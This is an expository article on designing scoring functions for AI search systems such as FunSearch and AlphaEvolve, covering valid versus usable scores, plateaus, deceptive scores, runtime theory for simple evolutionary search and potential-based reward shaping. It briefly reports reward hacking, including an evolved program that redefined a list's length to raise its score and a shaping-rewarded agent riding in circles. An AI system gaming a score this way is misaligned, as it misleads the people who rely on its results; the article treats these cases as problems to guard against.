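# Designing scoring functions for AI search in mathematics and science

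## What a scoring function does in an AI search

AI search in mathematics and science is a way of finding objects that are hard to construct but easy to test, such as a large graph that avoids some pattern, a fast algorithm or a molecule with a useful property. A computer proposes many possibilities, gives each one a numerical score, and bases its next proposals on those with the best scores. In recent systems, a large language model (LLM) generates the proposals, mostly by writing programs. Two such systems are Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025). Both became known for their work on open problems in mathematics, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also includes applications in DNA sequencing, electricity grids and chip design.

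People can use an AI search system without knowing how to solve their problem, but they have to write the scoring function, often before they know what a solution looks like. A correct scoring function can still fail to distinguish better attempts from worse ones, which leaves the search without guidance. If the score is easy to improve, the function can reward results nobody wanted.

A *candidate* is anything the search proposes and scores, such as a construction, program, proof or molecule. The *scoring function* is the rule that gives each candidate a number, which the search tries to raise, or to lower if it is a loss. The *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate and computes its score. The *true objective* is what the people who set the problem want, whether or not the score captures it.

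### The loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. It asks for the largest set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, such that no three of the points lie on a line. The user supplies an evaluator and a short program in two parts. One part stays fixed: it goes through all the points in order of priority and adds each point that does not complete a line. The other part is the function that assigns the priorities, and at the start it returns zero for every point. Only this function evolves. One round runs as follows:

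1. FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from its database, with a preference for high-scoring and short ones.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, the lower one first, and adds the header of a new version with no body.
3. The LLM writes the body.
4. The evaluator runs the whole program and returns the number of points in the set, or no score at all if the set breaks the rule.
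5. A program that ran correctly goes into the database with its score and can become a parent in later rounds.

To keep the search from settling too early on one idea, FunSearch maintains several separate populations of programs and occasionally replaces the worst half of these populations with copies of good programs from the rest. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, where the best previously known set had 496. The published results took about a million LLM samples.

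*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) runs the same loop as FunSearch, but it can evolve a whole file instead of one function and needs thousands of LLM samples instead of millions. The system gives the LLM a parent program, along with some other programs as inspiration, and the LLM writes an edit to the parent. The system then applies the edit, scores the new program with an evaluator that it cannot modify, and adds the program to the database.

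This loop uses the score to choose which programs become parents, and also includes it in the prompt, where the LLM can read it. A difference large enough to affect the choice of parents may be too small for the LLM to interpret. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, a page in the AlphaEvolve user guide, warns that an LLM may not meaningfully distinguish between scores of 1e-7 and 1e-8, and recommends a readable range such as 0 to 100.

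### Search mode

A conventional local search can add and remove edges in a graph millions of times while an LLM writes a few programs, and that advantage is hard to overcome when the scoring function is quick to compute. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaEvolve addresses this. In *search mode*, each evolved program is itself a search routine. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best object it finds. One slow LLM call can therefore start a fast search that tries millions of objects.

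The routine can start from the best object found so far and has to improve on it. Routines that explore broadly may therefore do well early in a run, while routines that make fine adjustments may do well later. Several routines, run in sequence, often produce the final object, which makes the process harder to interpret, though mathematicians can still study the object.

Evolving a search routine also means that there can be two scores, one outside the candidate and one inside. Novikov and colleagues describe a case where the aim was to multiply two matrices with as few scalar multiplications as possible. The users fixed only the outer score, which was the lowest number of multiplications that a program reached, together with the share of random starts that reached it. The share lets AlphaEvolve rank two programs that reach the same number. The inner score was a loss for the program's own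 optimiser to reduce. AlphaEvolve rewrote that loss during the run, adding, among other things, a term that pushes entries towards whole and half numbers.

### Two demands on a score

A score has to be valid, meaning that a high score indicates a solution. It also has to be usable, meaning that among candidates that fail, better ones score higher than worse ones. A small problem illustrates the difference. The task is to find a graph on 20 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangle, where a triangle is three vertices that are all joined to each other. The best graph has 100 edges. Its vertices form two groups of ten, and every vertex in one group is joined to every vertex in the other.

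*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this problem to introduce a method that alternates a simple local search with a neural network trained on the best results. The paper notes that "there is no canonical score function attached to a problem" and offers two for this one. The first gives minus infinity to any graph with a triangle and otherwise counts edges. The second counts edges and subtracts 2 for each triangle. The table compares these with two cruder scores on six graphs.

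| Graph on 20 vertices | Triangles | Solved or not | Number of edges | Edges, or minus infinity if any triangle | Edges minus 2 per triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical result of adding edges at random without making triangles | 0 | 0 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Best graph with one edge missing | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Best graph | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best graph with one edge too many | 10 | 0 | 101 | minus infinity | 81 |
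| Every possible edge | 1,140 | 0 | 190 | minus infinity | −2,090 |

A score that records only whether a candidate solves the problem is valid but almost useless to a search. It is a *sparse score*, one that is the same for nearly all candidates. A region of candidates with equal scores is a *plateau*, where the score cannot guide the search. Charton and colleagues built 40,000 graphs by adding edges at random without creating a triangle. The best had 99 edges, one short of a solution, so a solved-or-not score would have given all 40,000 a zero, the same as an empty graph. Scoring by edge count instead let them select the top quarter and train the network on it. The local search, restarted from the network's 37,000 usable proposals, then reached 100 edges 46 times.

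The plain number of edges has the opposite fault. Any search can climb it, and the climb ends at the graph with every possible edge and 1,140 triangles. (A score for triangle-freeness alone fails too, since the empty graph gets full marks.)

"Edges minus 2 per triangle" meets both demands. If a graph has a triangle, deleting one of the triangle's edges lowers the score by 1 for the edge and raises it by at least 2 for the triangles that disappear. The score therefore rises by at least 1, so no graph with a triangle can have the highest score. Repeating this step until no triangles remain turns any graph with a score of s into a triangle-free graph with at least s edges. A penalty of half a point per triangle would be too small, because a single triangle on three vertices would score 2.5, while the best triangle-free graph on three vertices scores only 2.

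The solved-or-not score and the penalised score are examples of two broad types. The second type, a *graded score*, also ranks failed candidates by how close they seem to success. It can give *partial credit* for meeting part of the requirement, or subtract a *penalty* for breaking a constraint, usually a larger one for larger violations. A *hard gate* instead gives every invalid candidate the same failing score. The column with minus infinity combines a hard gate with a graded score. This combination is valid and ranks the triangle-free graphs well, but a search often reaches a graph where adding any edge would make a triangle. The gate gives every such addition the same failing score, while the penalty subtracts only one point for an edge that closes one triangle, and a later change may recover that point. Charton and colleagues write that the penalised version "often" gives slightly better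 results, but they are remarking from experience and don't provide a comparison.

FunSearch's cap set program avoids the choice. Its fixed part adds only points that the rule allows, so every set it finishes is valid and the gate in the evaluator rejects almost nothing. This works where someone can write a construction that never breaks the rule.

Google Cloud's guides disagree about how to score incorrect candidates. *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness as a hard gate, so that a wrong or infeasible candidate fails however fast or cheap it is, and calls this the primary defence against gaming of the metric. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends expressing even hard constraints as soft penalties, and giving a program that passes four of five tests 0.8 rather than no score. *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* combines the two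 approaches. Code with syntax or security faults gets a huge flat penalty, code that runs gets a graded penalty for the tests it fails, and only correct code has its performance measured. This resolves the disagreement for code that cannot run, but the two recommendations still conflict for code that runs and gives wrong answers, where each protects one of the two demands and weakens the other.

Some problems involve no conflict. Google Cloud's page on scoring has the example of a program that plays matches, where counting only matches won leaves many candidates tied. The suggested score is the number of matches won plus w times the share of possible points scored, with w below 1. Since the share never exceeds 1, points always add less than one win to the score, so they only break ties.

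A candidate that scores high without meeting the true objective is an *exploit*, also called reward hacking or cheating. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program defined a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. One defence is a *cross-check metric*, a second measure that people use to test high-scoring candidates but that does not guide the search. The paper uses the term more loosely, for secondary metrics that help rule out obviously pathological results.

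### Which problems suit the method

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch worked best when the problem had an efficient evaluator, the scoring feedback was "rich" enough to quantify improvement rather than binary, and the user could supply a program skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. They considered theorem proving out of scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof richly enough. They contrasted it with MAX-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that as many logical conditions as possible hold. MAX-SAT already comes with a graded score, the number of conditions that hold.

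AlphaEvolve relaxed two of FunSearch's three conditions. FunSearch needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, whereas Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. AlphaEvolve can also change a whole file rather than an isolated part of a program. The condition on feedback has been harder to relax. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, write that it excels at optimising a smooth score that a search can climb, but "sometimes struggles otherwise". A smooth score is one that changes a little when the candidate changes a little. The loop cannot run at all without an automatic score, so Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) limits the method to fields where people can measure progress clearly and systematically.

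### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about good and bad scores rest on four kinds of evidence. One kind is theorems, which give certainty about searches simple enough to analyse. An example is a search that flips random bits in a string and keeps the better of the old and new strings. For such a search, one can prove how the number of steps grows with problem size under different scores. These theorems apply to AlphaEvolve only by analogy, because it uses an LLM that reads the parent programs' code and scores before proposing changes, which is very different from flipping bits at random.

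User reports describe work with the real systems. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, using interviews and logs. In one exchange, about slicing every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible, the developers blamed a reward that was "too sparse". The mathematician proposed giving credit for slicing most of the edges, but added that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. The exchange does not include a measurement of whether partial credit helped. Even when a success follows a change of score, something else may have caused it. Georgiev and colleagues ran one experiment twice, on a problem about point sets in finite geometry, and the second time they only told AlphaEvolve that a construction of a certain size was possible. It immediately found far better constructions than before, although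 the score had not changed. Users also tend to report successes more than failures, though Georgiev and colleagues published both.

A controlled comparison holds the LLM, the prompt and the budget fixed and changes only the score. It can show whether the score caused a difference in results if there are enough runs, since two runs of the same search can give very different results. When Georgiev and colleagues compared different amounts of parallel computing, they averaged 100 runs at the lowest setting and 10 at the highest and still described the findings as noisy. The result of a comparison of scores applies most directly to the problems tested.

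An audit tests the winners of a finished search by independent means and counts how many meet the true objective. The count is direct evidence of the score's validity, but it provides little evidence of usability because the audit leaves out candidates that a different score might have kept in the search.

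## Theory: how the shape of the score sets the length of the search

Researchers have proved how many steps the simplest evolutionary search needs under different scores. In the standard setting, a candidate is a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and the solution is the string in which every bit is 1. The scores below are all valid, since each gives the solution the highest value and no failed candidate can beat it. They differ only in how they score the other strings. For strings of 30 bits, the average search takes a few hundred steps under one score and far longer than the age of the universe under another.

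The search is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one parent and makes one copy of it at a time:

1. It picks a string at random as the first parent.
2. It copies the parent and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so that one bit changes on average.
3. It scores the copy. If the copy scores at least as high as the parent, the copy becomes the new parent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3.

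The running time is the average number of strings the algorithm scores before it reaches the solution. Lehre (2026) explains in *Agentic Algorithm Design* that the field counts evaluations because it assumes they take most of the time. The standard reference for these running times is Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*. Some LLM systems also use a (1+1) loop. In LLaMEA, for example, an LLM mutates complete optimisation programs, according to *AgenticEvolve* (2026).

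| Score | Rule | Growth with n | Average steps for n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Number of ones | n log n | about 226 |
| LeadingOnes | Number of ones before the first zero | n² | 768 |
| Jump with k = 3 | Number of ones plus 3, except that a string with 28 ones scores 2 and one with 29 ones scores 1 | n³ | about 67,000 |
| Needle | 1 for the solution, 0 for every other string | 2^n | about 1.7 billion |
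| Trap | Number of zeros, except that the solution scores n + 1 | n^n | about 2 × 10^44 |

Doubling the length to 60 bits raises the OneMax figure to about 560, but it multiplies the Needle figure by a billion.

### Credit for every correct bit

The OneMax result follows from adding up waiting times. Suppose i bits are still wrong. The copy is better than its parent if one wrong bit flips and no other bit does. For any particular wrong bit, this happens with probability (1/n)(1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With i wrong bits, the chance of an improvement is at least i/(en), so the average wait for one is at most en/i steps. A random string has about n/2 wrong bits, and adding the waits from i = n/2 down to i = 1 gives an upper bound of roughly e × n × ln n. For n = 30, this is 277 steps, with at most about 5 for the first correction and about 82 for the last.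 The actual average is lower, about 226, because some steps improve the string by flipping several bits at once.

A blind search can hardly do better, because every bit that is wrong at the start has to flip at least once, and waiting for the last of them takes about n ln n steps. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) cites the more general result that order n log n is the best possible time for any search that makes each new string from a single earlier one and has no bias towards particular positions or bit values.

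The search time stays of order n log n even when the bits earn unequal credit. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, an earlier report version of the 2002 article, proved this for every linear function, meaning a score that adds a fixed weight for each bit. The first bit could be worth a million times as much as the last without changing the order of growth. The result does not extend to scores in which the credit for one bit depends on another. Droste and colleagues also found a score with terms for pairs of bits on which the search takes exponential time.

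### Credit in a fixed order

LeadingOnes gives credit for a correct bit only if every bit before it is also correct. The string 11011111 scores only 2, although seven of its eight bits are correct. An evaluator that runs a list of tests in order and stops at the first failure produces this kind of score.

To improve a string with i leading ones, the search must flip the first zero and keep the i ones before it. Each step has at least a 1/(en) chance of doing this, and the score can rise at most n times, so the search takes at most about e × n² steps on average. The actual average is about a third of this bound, partly because the bits after the first zero are random, so flipping that zero often raises the score by more than one. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives the average as about 0.86n². The exact formula in *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift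 Analysis* (2020) gives 768 steps for n = 30.

A score can offer an improvement at every point except the solution and still make the search too slow to be useful. A score has a single peak if every string except the solution can be improved by changing one bit. Mühlenbein conjectured that the algorithm needs only order n log n steps on every such score, and *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016) reports that Rudolph designed LeadingOnes to refute this. In 1998, Droste and colleagues proved that one single-peaked score takes exponential time. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) describes the construction behind results of this kind, the long path problem, in which the improvements form a very long path with no easy shortcuts.

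### No credit before the solution

On Needle, every failed copy ties with its parent, so the search accepts it and moves through the strings at random. At any given step, each of the 2^n strings is equally likely, so the search would need about 2^n steps if every step produced a different string. About 1/e of the steps, or 37%, flip no bits, and only the other 63% produce a different string. This raises the estimate to 2^n/0.63, or about 1.58 × 2^n steps.

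This estimate is correct, but the argument is not a proof, because each string depends on the one before it. Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer gave a fairly technical proof in 1999. Doerr and Kelley found a shorter one, along with an exact formula for any flip probability p. The average number of steps is the sum, over j from 1 to n, of

C(n, j) / (1 − (1 − 2p)^j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of n. These numbers add up to 2^n − 1, and most of the total comes from values of j near n/2. There, with p = 1/n, the term (1 − 2p)^j is close to 1/e, so the sum is again about 2^n/(1 − 1/e).

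For n = 30, the formula gives about 1.7 billion steps. Checking every string in turn would take at most 1.07 billion steps and half that on average, so the evolutionary search is about three times slower on average. FunSearch's published results, by comparison, took about a million samples. If the evolutionary search flips c bits per step on average, it takes about 2^n/(1 − e^(−c)) steps, which never falls below 2^n. Any other method that learns about the solution only from this score also needs about half of 2^n evaluations on average, because each failure rules out only one string.

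Many real scores lie between LeadingOnes and Needle, with credit for parts of the solution but not for every small step. Doerr and Kelley analysed a score of this type, BlockLeadingOnes. It divides the string into blocks of equal length and counts how many blocks are entirely correct before the first faulty one. Their exact formula gives these averages for n = 30:

| Bits per block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
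|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 768 | 950 | 1,210 | 2,200 | 17,200 | 231,000 | 1.7 billion |

The score is LeadingOnes when each block is one bit long and Needle when a single block holds all 30 bits. The search takes about three times as long with credit for every five bits as with credit for every bit, which most users could tolerate, but 22 times as long with credit for every ten. The time grows only with the square of n for a fixed block length, while each extra bit in a block eventually almost doubles it. The largest step that earns no credit therefore matters more than the size of the whole problem, so the person who writes the score should look for that step.

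### Credit in the wrong direction

Jump rewards ones until the string is close to the solution, then penalizes them. With k = 3 and n = 30, the search climbs easily to 27 ones. Strings with 28 or 29 ones score lower than all others, so the search rejects them. It can finish only by flipping the last three zeros and no other bits in a single step, which has a chance of about 1 in 67,000. In general, the last step takes on the order of n^k attempts.

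A hard gate can create the same kind of gap as in Jump if every short route from a good valid candidate to the best one passes through invalid candidates. This search rejects any drop in score, so it makes no difference how low the failing score is.

Even a fairly small gap can cancel the benefit of the climb. With k = 6, the average is about 1.6 billion steps, nearly the same as on Needle, even though the score correctly guides the search to 24 of the 30 bits. With k = 7, the average is about 48 billion steps, and the search would be faster without any guidance.

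Trap is the extreme case, equivalent to Jump with k = n. The search quickly collects zeros, as it collects ones on OneMax, and almost always reaches the string of all zeros. It can then improve only by flipping all 30 bits at once, which has a chance of 1 in 30^30 at each step. With this score, the search is therefore far slower than checking every string, which takes 2^30 evaluations.

### Plateaus and deception

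Search fails on Needle and Trap for different reasons. Needle is one large plateau, whereas Trap is *deceptive*: its score leads the search away from the solution.

On a 30-bit string with the same OneMax-style climb up to 27 ones, the time needed for the last three bits depends on the shape of the score there. If the score still rewards each correct bit, they take about 140 steps. If the strings with 27, 28 and 29 ones all tie, the search has to cross a plateau of 4,525 strings. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) shows that, for large n, the time on such a plateau is its size multiplied by the average wait for a step that flips between one and k bits. Here k is 3, which gives about 7,000 steps. If the score is deceptive over the last three bits, as in Jump, they take about 67,000 steps.

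Crossing the plateau takes longer than its small width suggests because random changes tend to undo progress. In a string with three wrong bits out of 30, flipping a random bit corrects a wrong one with probability 1/10 and spoils a correct one with probability 9/10. On OneMax the search rejects the worse copies, but on a plateau it accepts them.

A large plateau can still be harmless, because the delay depends on how hard the plateau is to leave, and size only partly determines that. Half of all strings begin with a zero and so tie at a LeadingOnes score of 0, but flipping that first bit always raises the score. Doerr and Kelley also mention problems with thin plateaus, such as finding Eulerian cycles in a graph, where the search behaves like a random walk along a line. Crossing such a plateau takes time at most on the order of its length squared.

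Runtime theory describes the difference between the two failures using *drift*, the average change per step in some measure of distance to the solution. In Lehre's account of the main theorem, if the search gets closer by at least ε per step on average, the expected time is at most the starting distance divided by ε. On OneMax, the number of wrong bits works as the distance. Trap pushes the search to increase this number. Doerr and Kelley note that a plateau has no natural measure of progress, which made even the simple Needle problem difficult to analyse.

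Plateaus and deceptive scores also need different remedies. On a plateau, the score needs to include more information so that tied candidates receive different scores. With a deceptive score, extra running time mostly brings the search back to the same wrong peak, so the designer has to change or remove the misleading part of the score, or use novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different from earlier ones.

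Deception is harder to notice than a plateau because the score rises as it would in a successful run. Trying to fix a plateau can also introduce deception. OneMax and Trap both add partial credit for the strings that fail in Needle. OneMax cuts the search from 1.7 billion steps to about 226, while Trap lengthens it to 2 × 10^44.

### Rescaling the score

The (1+1) algorithm uses the score only to check whether the copy does at least as well as its parent. Doubling every score, cubing it or replacing s with 2^s keeps the candidates in the same order, so every comparison has the same result, and with the same random flips the search visits the same strings. Such rescaling therefore cannot remove a plateau, because equal scores remain equal, or deception, because the order is unchanged.

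Rounding does change the search, since it makes different scores equal. BlockLeadingOnes is LeadingOnes divided by the block length and rounded down, so the table of block lengths also shows how much rounding slows the search. Rounding to multiples of 2 adds about a quarter to the running time, and rounding to multiples of 10 multiplies it by 22.

The size of the scores matters when a search uses more than their ranks. Doerr and Kelley point out that even adding 1 to every score can affect a search that picks parents in proportion to their scores. If two candidates score 1 and 2, the better one becomes a parent twice as often as the other, but after adding 100 to both scores, the chances are 50.2% and 49.8%. FunSearch may be sensitive to such changes, since *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it as sampling candidates relative to their performance. Simulated annealing,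 a common method for local search, accepts a worse candidate with a probability that depends on how much worse it is, so a program in AlphaEvolve's search mode that uses this method would also respond to the scale of its inner score.

Scale can also matter when an LLM reads the score in its prompt. Two scales that rank candidates identically then produce different prompts, and the LLM may respond to them differently, which is why Google Cloud advises using a readable range. The theorems about the (1+1) algorithm do not cover this effect.

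### What changes when a language model proposes the candidates

The theorems assume blind mutation. An LLM told to "find the string of 30 ones" can write the answer on its first attempt under any of the five scores. This case is trivial, but it shows why a Needle for random mutation need not be one for an LLM, which can use knowledge from its training and the prompt that the score does not contain. In the finite-geometry experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, a hint in the prompt improved AlphaEvolve's constructions while the score stayed the same. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* also cites a finding by Gideoni and colleagues that domain knowledge can materially affect the search, including on circle packing.

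Lehre gives a proved example of how much knowledge of a problem can shorten a search. He gave LLM agents a definition of each problem class and its basic properties, and asked them to design a search algorithm and prove a bound on its running time. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the results. On a problem called CycleUncover, the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time, while an algorithm designed by an agent needs only order n². Both algorithms get information about the hidden instance from the same score. Across eight problem classes, 12 of 15 runs with frontier models produced a verified bound. The LLM designed the search algorithm in advance and did not propose candidates during the search, so the result does not give a running time for a system like AlphaEvolve.

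For searches in which the LLM does propose the candidates, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, recorded the programs and their scores. They ran an evolutionary system on six tasks with up to 2,000 evaluations per run, using six LLMs that newer models have since overtaken, among them GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. They treated two programs as neighbours if the LLM had produced one from the other. The landscapes were rugged, with many local peaks, and they differed between tasks:

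- In most of the tasks on routing and packing, about 80% of the programs fell within the best fifth of the range of scores. This may overstate how easy the tasks were, because a few very bad programs can stretch the range and push all the others towards the good end.
- In Mountain Car, where a program has to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, most programs scored badly and a few scored very well, with almost none in between.
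- In a task that asked for a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of the programs were far from the best score. The authors attribute this to small changes in a formula having large effects on its fit.

The Mountain Car result is the most relevant to the Needle theorem. The score offered almost no intermediate steps, but some programs still reached the top. Mountain Car is a textbook problem, so the LLMs may have known the usual solution. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and LLMs might not have the same advantage on a new research problem.

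Their comparison of LLMs on the travelling salesman problem also suggests that the landscape depends on the LLM as well as the score. On the same task, the network of parent and child programs was three times as dense with GLM-3-Turbo as with DeepSeek-Chat.

A good score can also lose its benefit because of how the LLM makes changes. *Position* (2025), a paper on how the resources LLM agents need grow with the size of a problem, considers an idealised LLM that rewrites all k blocks of a solution in each attempt and gets each block right half the time. It needs about 2^k attempts to get them all right at once, or about a million for 20 blocks. Partial credit for correct blocks would not help, because every attempt rewrites them too. Systems such as AlphaEvolve ask the LLM to edit the parent solution, which can preserve the correct blocks and make partial credit useful.

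On a plateau, an LLM may explore less than random mutation does. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had an LLM change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so no score influenced the sequence. They repeated this with 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs. In 87% of the sequences, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, so at most about 20 of the 300 changes produced a new one. Standard random mutation did not show comparable repetition.

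The random walk in the Needle theorem eventually reaches every string, but a search that keeps returning to a few structures may never find a solution outside them. If the solution has one of the structures the LLM tends to produce, this repetition could speed up the search. The experiment used short programs in a restricted language and gave the LLM no problem to solve, so its figures may not apply to a full system. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also keep many parents, which may reduce the repetition.

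Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, have begun to develop a theory for informed mutation. In their simplest model, a candidate is a number, and its score is the number itself. New candidates come from a standard normal distribution, and a mutation multiplies the parent by a factor μ and adds random noise. Leaving aside the combination of two parents, the result depends on μ:

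- If μ is below 1, mutation pulls candidates back towards the average. The best score after N attempts then grows only like the square root of log N.
- If μ is exactly 1, the best score grows in proportion to N.
- If μ is above 1, it grows exponentially.

The score is the same in all three cases, so the speed of the search here depends only on the quality of the mutations. The model does not show which case describes a real LLM, and the case that applies could change during a run as the candidates move beyond what the LLM can already improve.

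## Theory: when partial credit and penalties keep the original goal

Partial credit and penalties change which candidates score highest, so they can speed up a search but also steer it towards the wrong candidates. Researchers in reinforcement learning and constrained optimisation have proved when these additions leave the best candidate unchanged. The best-known of these theorems in reinforcement learning, on potential-based shaping, does not help a search that scores only finished candidates, but the reason it does not help shows what useful partial credit has to do.

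### A bonus for progress

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each and receiving a reward after it. Its rule for choosing actions is a *policy*, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. If the only reward comes at the goal, the agent has the same difficulty as a search with a sparse score. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way.

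Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, receiving a reward on one part of each circle and no penalty on the rest.

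Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions scores −1 and the move into the goal scores 100, so going directly to the goal from the first position totals 97. If each forward move between positions also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward once and back once earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. The agent can repeat these two moves without end, so it always gains by delaying the goal for another round.

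A penalty of 3 points for each move back fixes this. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus, and every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 points more than it did originally. The direct route rises from 97 to 106, and a route with one round trip rises from 95 to 104.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The designer chooses a function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each state a number. For every move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

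F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof idea is a telescoping sum, in which neighbouring terms cancel. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

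The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. For an episode of any length, only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, the potentials sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. Every policy's total reward then changes by the same constant, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

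*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive bonus. The theorem fixes only the discounted sum of the bonuses, which is enough to stop a policy from gaining by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, whose full statement *Robusta* (2021) reproduces. For any bonus without this form, there are transitions and rewards for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. This result matters to a designer who knows nothing about the task. For a particular task, other changes can also be safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all of them.

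### A safe bonus can still be a poor guide

The theorem holds for every potential, including a useless one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested how much the choice of potential matters. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid while seeing only a small area around itself. In one of the two tasks, it had to pass through a single gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The experiments changed only the reward signal and used ten runs per condition.

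- With a potential based on the shortest walkable path to the goal, the agent learned the lava task faster than with the sparse reward alone.
- With a potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, they found no difference in learning speed from the sparse reward.
- With a bonus for progress and no charge for moving back, none of the 20 runs learned the task. Shuttling for ever between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while reaching the goal paid less than 1.

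The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end states, where it had to be zero, so any step that ended the episode brought a bonus. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12. The total bonus over a whole episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying was never the optimal policy. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the bonus for each step, not to the total.

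The ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from there. Klassen notes that this potential makes the optimal value of every state zero and makes learning easy. But computing it would mean already having solved the problem, so in practice people use an estimate.

### Why shaping cannot help when only finished candidates get a score

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a shaping bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but takes its initial action-value estimates from the potential. The bonus therefore works as a first guess about the value of intermediate steps. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't estimate those values. They score a finished candidate, and by then any shaping bonuses would have added up to a constant.

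For example, in Needle only the string of 30 ones scores a point. Suppose a program writes a string one bit at a time and receives a shaping bonus with γ = 1, where the potential is the number of ones so far and drops to zero when the string is finished. A string with 29 ones gains 29 bonus points along the way and loses them all at the end. The solution gains 30, loses 30 and keeps its 1 point for being correct. These totals are the same as without the bonus, so an evolutionary search that compares only totals still needs about 1.7 billion steps.

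If the designer leaves out the final deduction, the total becomes the number of ones, plus 1 for the solution. This total ranks the strings exactly as OneMax does, and the search takes about 226 steps. But the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. For example, a potential that counts zeros would be harmless under the theorem, but without the final deduction it gives the string of all zeros 30 points and the solution only 1.

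*PhysEDA* (2026), on electronic circuit design, presents a similar case. Every run starts from an empty layout, and the total shaping bonus depends only on the finished layout. If two finished layouts receive different totals, the difference is ordinary partial credit, and the designer of the scoring function has to justify it separately.

Shaping could still be useful inside a candidate program. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, an evolved program might train its own step-by-step learner, and a potential function could guide that learner while the outer score stays the same.

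### Partial credit as a tie-breaker

Useful partial credit for finished candidates must change the order of the failures without lifting any of them above a success. Google Cloud's formula for a program that plays matches does this:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible), with w below 1.

If w is below 1, a program with more wins always scores higher, regardless of points. At w = 1, a program that scored every possible point can tie with one that won one more match but scored no points, and above 1 the program with fewer wins can score higher.

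| Program | Wins | Share of points | Score with w = 0.9 | Score with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 40% | 4.36 | 5.2 |
| B | 3 | 90% | 3.81 | 5.7 |

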